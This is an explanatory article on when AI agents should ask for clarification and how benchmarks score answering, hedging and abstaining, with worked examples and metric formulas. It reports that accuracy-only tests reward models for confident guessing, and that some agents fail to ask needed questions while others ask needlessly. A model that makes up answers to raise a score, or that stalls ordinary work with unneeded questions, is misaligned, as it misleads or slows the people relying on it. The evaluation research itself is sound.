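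When asking was optional, most models were bad at judging when to ask. After a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the incomplete problems and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut those figures to 18% and 3%. The same instruction had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked anything, while Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on nearly every problem, complete or not.

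Newer models still have trouble deciding when to ask for clarification. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and other recent models. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. Another method, which writes several versions of a program and asks about where their behavior differs, asked many unnecessary questions. CONTRA adds a step that filters questions, and with all four agents tested it best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones.

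More questions don't always help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask only about missing details that affect the result and that a user is likely to know. Agents that used its questions solved as many incomplete problems as agents that used GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A user can usually say what error message appeared, but probably not which part of the program's internal error handling failed, which the agent can often find out by reading the code.

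An agent also needs to distinguish doubt about the request from doubt about its own work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next step, and must ask for clarification when its doubt about the request reaches a set level. It is instructed to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. If the developer doesn't mind which accounts go first, the agent has no reason to ask. If the agent knows what the developer wants but isn't sure that its code works, it should run a test instead of asking.

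### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026 Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks it asked in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. These figures don't show whether the questions were necessary, or how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

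When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Such a shortlist gives a developer more to work with than "Please clarify your request". Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and saw each action only in isolation. If it is about right, agents can usually proceed on a stated assumption and ask only before the few steps that can't be undone. An agent clearing out old accounts could archive the closed ones, say so, and ask before deleting anything.

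## Scoring a policy for answering, hedging and abstaining

A designer who changes when a system answers, hedges or abstains needs a way to tell whether the change has helped. Suppose three systems face the same 100 questions:

- System A gives a bare answer to every question, and gets 65 right and 35 wrong.
- System B answers 50 questions, with 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.
- System C gives the same 50 answers as B and adds a flagged guess on each of the other 50. Of these guesses, 20 are right and 30 are wrong.

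All three could be the same model under different policies. A presents its doubtful answers as fact, B withholds them, and C shows them with a warning.

On accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, A and C both score 65 and B scores 45. If each wrong answer loses a point and the scorer ignores the flags, A and C drop to 30 and B leads with 40. C can score higher than A only if the scorer treats flagged guesses differently. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a flagged guess earns 0.7 if right and loses 0.3 if wrong. C then scores 40 + 14 − 9 = 45, the highest of the three.

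That lead is less secure when mistakes cost more:

| Points lost for a bare wrong answer | A | B | C, ignoring flags | C, if a flagged error loses 0.3 | C, if a flagged error loses 30% of the full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 45 | 65 | 50 | 59 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | −40 | 30 | −40 | 35 | 17 |
| 9 | −250 | 0 | −250 | 5 | −67 |

At a penalty of 3, the choice between B and C depends on how much harm a flagged error does. If people check every flagged guess, they lose only the time spent checking, however high the stakes, and C scores 5 points higher than B. If some people act on the guess without checking it, the loss grows with the stakes, and B scores 13 points higher than C.

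A small fixed loss for flagged errors can also reward a system for flagging everything. A system that flagged all 100 of its answers would score 35 at any penalty, which ties with C at a penalty of 3 and beats it at higher ones, but its flags wouldn't help people decide which answers to check.

### Risk and coverage

B has a coverage of 50%, and 10% of its answers are wrong. A has a coverage of 100%, and 35% of its answers are wrong. Researchers call the second figure in each pair the *selective risk*:

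selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given.

A *risk-coverage curve* plots this risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A good score means that the model is accurate and that it tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If policies A, B and C use the same model, they have the same curve, so AURC can help a designer choose a model but not choose between these policies.

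Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) examine another weakness of AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. At low coverage the system has given very few answers, so a single confident mistake raises the selective risk sharply. Suppose two models each rank ten answers from most to least confident. The first model is wrong on its first and last answers, and the second is wrong on its fourth, fifth and sixth. The first makes fewer mistakes and has the higher AUROC, 0.50 compared with 0.43. But its average selective risk over the ten levels of coverage is 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the second, so AURC ranks the worse model higher.

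Traub and colleagues correct this by dividing by all the questions instead of only those answered:

generalised risk = wrong answers given / all questions.

The area under the new curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and on *a*, the model's accuracy when it answers everything:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

This gives 0.10 for the first model and 0.165 for the second, which ranks them correctly. The model behind A, B and C, which has one confidence level for each half of the questions, has an AUROC of 0.77 and an AUGRC of 0.11. That AUGRC means that if a designer set the coverage at random, 11% of questions would get a wrong answer on average.

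In a comparison of 13 ways to measure confidence on six sets of images, the correction changed the top three on five of the sets. On one set, a few very confident mistakes out of 446 gave the better AURC score to the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. Many of those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the better method may have lost because of errors in the labels.

Selective risk is still the right measure for someone deciding how far to trust an answer they have just received. AUGRC suits a designer who hasn't yet chosen a threshold, though it gives weight to coverage levels nobody would use. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area when some levels are irrelevant. Neither area gives credit for a flagged guess.

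### Combining answers and silences in one score

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, propose a score called c@1. With *R* right answers and *U* unanswered questions out of *n*, it is

c@1 = (*R* + *U* × *R*/*n*) / *n*.

Each unanswered question earns *R*/*n*, the share of all questions that the system got right. A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.675. C scores 0.65 if its flagged guesses count as answers and 0.675 if they count as abstentions, so it can't beat B.

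The c@1 measure can distinguish between systems with the same accuracy. In a 2009 competition with 500 questions, one system got 237 right and 156 wrong, and left 107 unanswered. Another answered all 500, getting 236 right and 264 wrong. Both had an accuracy of 0.47, but the first scored 0.58 on c@1 and the second 0.47.

Peñas and Rodrigo considered other values for an unanswered question. A value of 0 gives ordinary accuracy, and a value of 1 gives full marks for saying nothing. If the value were the share of given answers that were right, a system could answer one question it was sure of and score 100%. A constant value of 0.5 ranks systems exactly as a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer does, but they object that this figure is arbitrary and ignores how well the system performs.

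Their solution has its own drawback, because the confidence needed to justify a guess now depends on the system's record and not on how much a mistake harms the user. Suppose B answers 20 of the 50 questions it had skipped and gets 8 right. Its c@1 rises from 0.675 to 0.689. If it answers all 50 and gets 20 right, its c@1 falls to 0.65. The guesses are 40% accurate in both cases, so a user who gains from the first 20 would also gain from the other 30.

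A score with a stated penalty avoids this problem. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, wanted to evaluate systems that answer questions about pictures, including for people with visual impairments who may be unable to check the answer. Their measure, *effective reliability*, is the average over all questions of

- the answer's accuracy, if the system answers and is at least partly right
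- −*c*, if it answers and is entirely wrong
- 0, if it abstains.

With *c* set to 1, A and C score 0.30 and B scores 0.40. The model behind all three has an accuracy of 0.65, so a system that used it and abstained exactly when it would have been wrong would score 0.65. B could therefore gain up to 0.25 by choosing better when to abstain.

Partial credit makes the score less reliable when *c* is large. Ten people had answered each question about a picture. An answer that matched at least four of them earned full credit, while an answer that matched just one earned 0.3. With a penalty of 100, which Whitehead and colleagues also used, a system that gave an odd answer gained 0.3 points if one of the ten people had given the same answer and lost 100 if none had.

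They also report coverage at a fixed risk, which suits a user who can say how many errors are tolerable but not how much harm each one does. When at most 1% of answers could be wrong, models with over 70% accuracy could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions if they used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain. For one model, a separately trained component raised coverage from 6.8% to 15.6%.

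### Net benefit across thresholds

Vickers and Elkin introduced *net benefit* in 2006 to judge medical tests and prediction models. If *t* is the probability of disease at which a patient would just be willing to have treatment, then

net benefit = ill patients treated / all patients − (healthy patients treated / all patients) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

With the earlier payoffs for pneumonia, *t* is 20%, so each unneeded treatment cancels out a quarter of a needed one. For questions and answers, *t*/(1 − *t*) is the penalty *L* from Chow's rule.

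Net benefit differs from a single penalised score because the designer calculates it for many thresholds. Each time, the calculation assumes that people act only on predictions that pass their threshold. Suppose that C states 90% confidence in its first 50 answers and 40% in its guesses, and that people act on every bare answer from A and B. Per 100 questions, the net benefit is then:

| User's threshold | A | B | C, with percentages |
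|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 44 | 56 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | −75 | 25 | 25 |
| 95% | −600 | −50 | 0 |

C is at least as good as A and B for every user, as Blackwell's theorem predicts. The designer also doesn't have to invent payoffs for a flagged guess, because its value comes from letting different people act differently.

The measure can still overstate C's value if people treat 40% as a yes, or understate it if they use a guess as a lead. A 40% guess gets no credit for a user whose threshold is 50%, even if checking it would have saved them a long search. The choice of thresholds also matters, because a curve that runs from 1% to 99% may make a system look useful only at thresholds that no real user has.

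### Stated confidence and ranges

The usual score for a flagged guess with a percentage is the *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier. It is the average of the squared penalty in RLCR, which rewards honest percentages:

(*q* − *c*)²,

where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. C scores 0.165 with its percentages of 90% and 40%. Stating 65% for everything would be equally well calibrated, but would score 0.23 because it gives no sign of which answers are doubtful. Stating 100% for everything would score 0.35.

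The Brier score has no natural value for an abstention. If the scorer leaves out the questions that B skipped, B scores 0.09 on its 50 answers at 90% confidence. B then looks much better than C, which gave the same 50 answers plus others. A fair comparison needs a confidence from both systems on every question. The score also doesn't show whether the answers are useful, since a system that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect score of 0.

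A policy with a better Brier score can also lead a particular user to worse decisions. Suppose C overstated its confidence as 99% and 70%. Its Brier score of 0.21 would still be better than that of a policy that always stated 65%. But a user who acts only on answers with at least 67% confidence would act on all 100 of C's answers and lose about 6 points. With a constant 65%, the same user would act on none and lose nothing. The Brier score in effect averages over users with every possible threshold, so a designer who knows the users' threshold should also calculate the net benefit at that threshold.

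Ranges need a score that takes account of their width. For a range said to contain the truth with probability 1 − *α*, the *interval score* is

width + (2/*α*) × distance from the truth to the nearest end, if the truth is outside.

Lower scores are again better. For a 90% range, each unit of width adds 1 point to the score, and each unit by which the range misses the truth adds 20. So extending one end by a unit is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the truth lies beyond it. An adviser who follows this rule at both ends gives a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

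People preferred "140–150" to "50–300" as an estimate of the number of countries in the United Nations, when the truth was 159. As 90% ranges, the two estimates score 190 and 250, where lower is better, so the narrow one scores better despite missing the truth. As 95% ranges, they score 370 and 250, so the wide one scores better. The preference was therefore reasonable if people took the ranges as fairly confident guesses, but not if they took them as near-guarantees.

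The interval score penalizes equal misses below and above a range equally, which may not suit the user. A guest who relies on a range for the last bus will miss it if it leaves before the range begins, but will only wait longer if it leaves after the range ends. The score also depends on the units, so averaging scores for ranges in minutes with scores for ranges in years would let the question with the largest numbers determine the result.

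### Why a correct pair earns more than half a point

The simplest score for a shortlist is *discounted accuracy*. A list of *s* candidates earns 1/*s* if it contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a pair that contains it earns 0.5. Adding a second candidate never raises the expected score if the first is at least as likely to be right. If the first has probability *p* and the second *r*, the pair earns ½(*p* + *r*) on average, which is at most *p* when *r* ≤ *p*.

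*Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) derives a score that adds a reward for avoiding risk. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) explains the idea with two doctors choosing between two diagnoses. "Doctor random" picks one by chance, while "doctor vacuous" always names both. Both average 0.5 per patient, but the first doctor scores either 0 or 1 each time, while the second always scores 0.5. A hospital manager who dislikes risk prefers the steady result, so would value a pair that includes the right diagnosis at more than 0.5. The usual values are 0.65 for a mild dislike of risk and 0.80 for a stronger one.

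For longer lists, the score for a correct list of *s* candidates is

*δ*/*s* − *γ*/*s*².

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives two typical settings for *δ* and *γ*. Setting them to 1.6 and 0.6 makes a correct pair worth 0.65, and setting them to 2.2 and 1.2 makes it worth 0.80. A correct list of three then earns 0.47 or 0.60, respectively, instead of 0.33.

The best reply depends on whether a pair of answers that includes the correct one scores 0.65 or 0.80. Suppose a chatbot assigns a 60% probability to 11:10 and 25% to 11:25. Naming only 11:10 scores 0.60 on average. Naming both times averages 0.55 under the lower setting and 0.68 under the higher one. In general, the chatbot should name the second candidate too if it is more than 54% as likely as the first under the lower setting, or more than 25% as likely under the higher one.

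The argument from risk is strongest when each case matters on its own. Over thousands of patients, the first doctor's luck evens out, so a manager who cares only about the total has little reason to give the second doctor extra credit. A more practical reason for the extra credit is that naming a pair of diagnoses lets another doctor order a test to tell them apart. But every pair gets the same extra credit, so "a cold or flu" gets as much as "a strained muscle or a heart attack", though the right next step is much more urgent in the second case.

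*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) says that the value of a pair should be set in discussion with the decision-maker, and uses 0.65 and 0.80 only as reasonable examples. This family of scores is still used, partly because the best list can be found quickly. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) notes that the time this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates.

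### Stating the penalty in the question

Most tests of language models use plain accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026; preprint September 2025) that this is one reason models keep making things up. Developers choose training methods and models partly by accuracy, which a guess can raise but never lower, so they favour models that guess.

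Of the ten influential tests examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points out of 10 as a reply that doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some invented facts could get 5 or 6.

They also compared two older OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong because it abstained much more. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score −56 and GPT-5-mini −5. When the prompt told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

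Their remedy, which they call an *open rubric*, is to state the scoring rule in each question. The prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.75. A model should then answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The threshold would be the same if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and abstaining earned 0.

To test the effect on incentives, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce made-up answers. The model answers twice, and the system abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows scores before and after this check.

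| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule says errors are free | Score, rule states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks at accuracy would reject the check if no rule were stated, but the check improves every score when there is a stated rule. The middle column is less surprising than it looks, because when errors carried no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. But this also supports the case for stating the rule, since a system can only adapt in this way if it is given the rule.

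Stating the scoring rule makes a test fair, but it doesn't establish what the rule should be. Kalai and colleagues say that "utility is context-specific". Overstating a lift's capacity, for example, does more harm than making up a meaning for an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student to study. Kalai and colleagues also accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a stated rule is closer to normal use. A model could do well when the scoring rule is stated and still be poor at working out the stakes from an ordinary question.

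Kalai and colleagues' scheme counts every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so a hedged answer such as "the 1870s, most likely 1874" has to go into one of those groups. C scores the same as A if the grader ignores the hedge, and the same as B if the grader treats it as an abstention. Either way, a developer has no reason to build C. The researchers say that they deliberately kept the groups simple and that it would be desirable to extend tests to phrases such as "I would guess...".

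A prompt could also state the scores for hedges. It could use those from the earlier example of marking doubtful code, where flagging is the best choice between 30% and 70% confidence. For coarser answers, it could list the credit for naming the correct year, decade or century.

### How *AA-Omniscience* scores partial answers

*AA-Omniscience* uses a penalty of 1. With *c* right answers, *p* partial answers, *i* wrong answers and *a* abstentions, its index is

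100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index gives a partial answer no credit, the same as an abstention. For example, one question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton, and "25" counts as partial. It earns no credit, even though an engineer making a rough estimate would find it almost as useful as the exact figure.

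The grading instructions treat other hedges in much the same way. In one example, a model doesn't know who first proposed a famous thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, yet the reply counts as not attempted. Another example marks "1.5" wrong because the full version number is 1.5.0, so a less specific answer can lose a point. Models are also prompted to give just the answer with no explanation, which leaves little room for a hedge. The index therefore measures how well a model chooses between giving a bare answer and abstaining.

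When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth. The test's developers suggested that a later version might halve the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would score 25 instead of 0.

Scores are now far higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, scoring 67, 65 and 64 at different effort settings. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The penalty is still 1.

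The top setting of Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right. A score of 67 then implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong, and that the remaining 9% are partial answers or abstentions. When it doesn't give the right answer, it is therefore wrong more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A low rate shows that a model seldom guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer, but it doesn't show that the model knows much. The metric can also make a knowledgeable model look careless. If two models each give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but one gets 79 right and the other gets 20 right, their hallucination rates are 57% and 15%.

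Because of this, a model can become more useful and still score slightly lower on the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 turned partial answers or abstentions on 1% of the questions into right answers. The accuracy part of its score would rise by 0.10 points, but the other part would fall by about 0.14 points, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

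### Building a score from users' costs

1. **Ask users what replies are worth to them.** Concrete choices are easier to answer than questions about utility. Someone who doesn't want a bare answer unless it is at least 75% likely to be right has, in effect, set a penalty of 3. Someone who can't choose between a single answer that is right 60% of the time and a pair that contains the right answer 80% of the time values a correct pair at 0.75. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for finding out how people feel about shortlists. The designer should also ask what users would do without an answer, because abstaining is worth 0 only by comparison with that.

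2. **Report results over a range of costs.** Between A and B alone, A is better below a penalty of 0.67 and B is better above it. Above a penalty of 9, giving no answers at all is better than either. A reader who knows these crossing points can pick the right system without accepting the designer's view of the stakes. The report should also say how large the uncertainty is. C's lead of 5 points over B on 100 questions could easily be luck, since chance alone would move it by about 3.5 points either way. On 400 similar questions the lead would be 20 points, give or take 7.

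3. **Count over-abstention.** After every abstention, ask the system for its best guess and stated confidence, and work out what showing them would have been worth. The 2009 competition that Peñas and Rodrigo used did part of this by letting systems submit their best candidate for a question they had left unanswered. The total isn't enough, because it can combine good and bad guesses. Suppose 25 of B's 50 withheld guesses had a 60% chance of being right and the other 25 had a 20% chance. With payoffs of 0.7 and −0.3, showing the first group would gain 7.5 points and showing the second would lose 2.5. B over-abstained on 25 questions, not 50. The designer should also ask for a coarser answer.

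4. **Test the policy with people.** The payoffs for flagged guesses depend on what people do with them. Assign people at random to A, B or C, let them use a phone or a search engine as they normally would, and measure the time or money they gain or lose. The figures of 0.7 and −0.3 assume that people reject many of the wrong guesses, perhaps because they check. If people instead follow half of C's flagged guesses whether they are right or wrong, then at a penalty of 1 the guesses lose 5 points instead of gaining 5. C would score 35, and B's silence would be the better policy.
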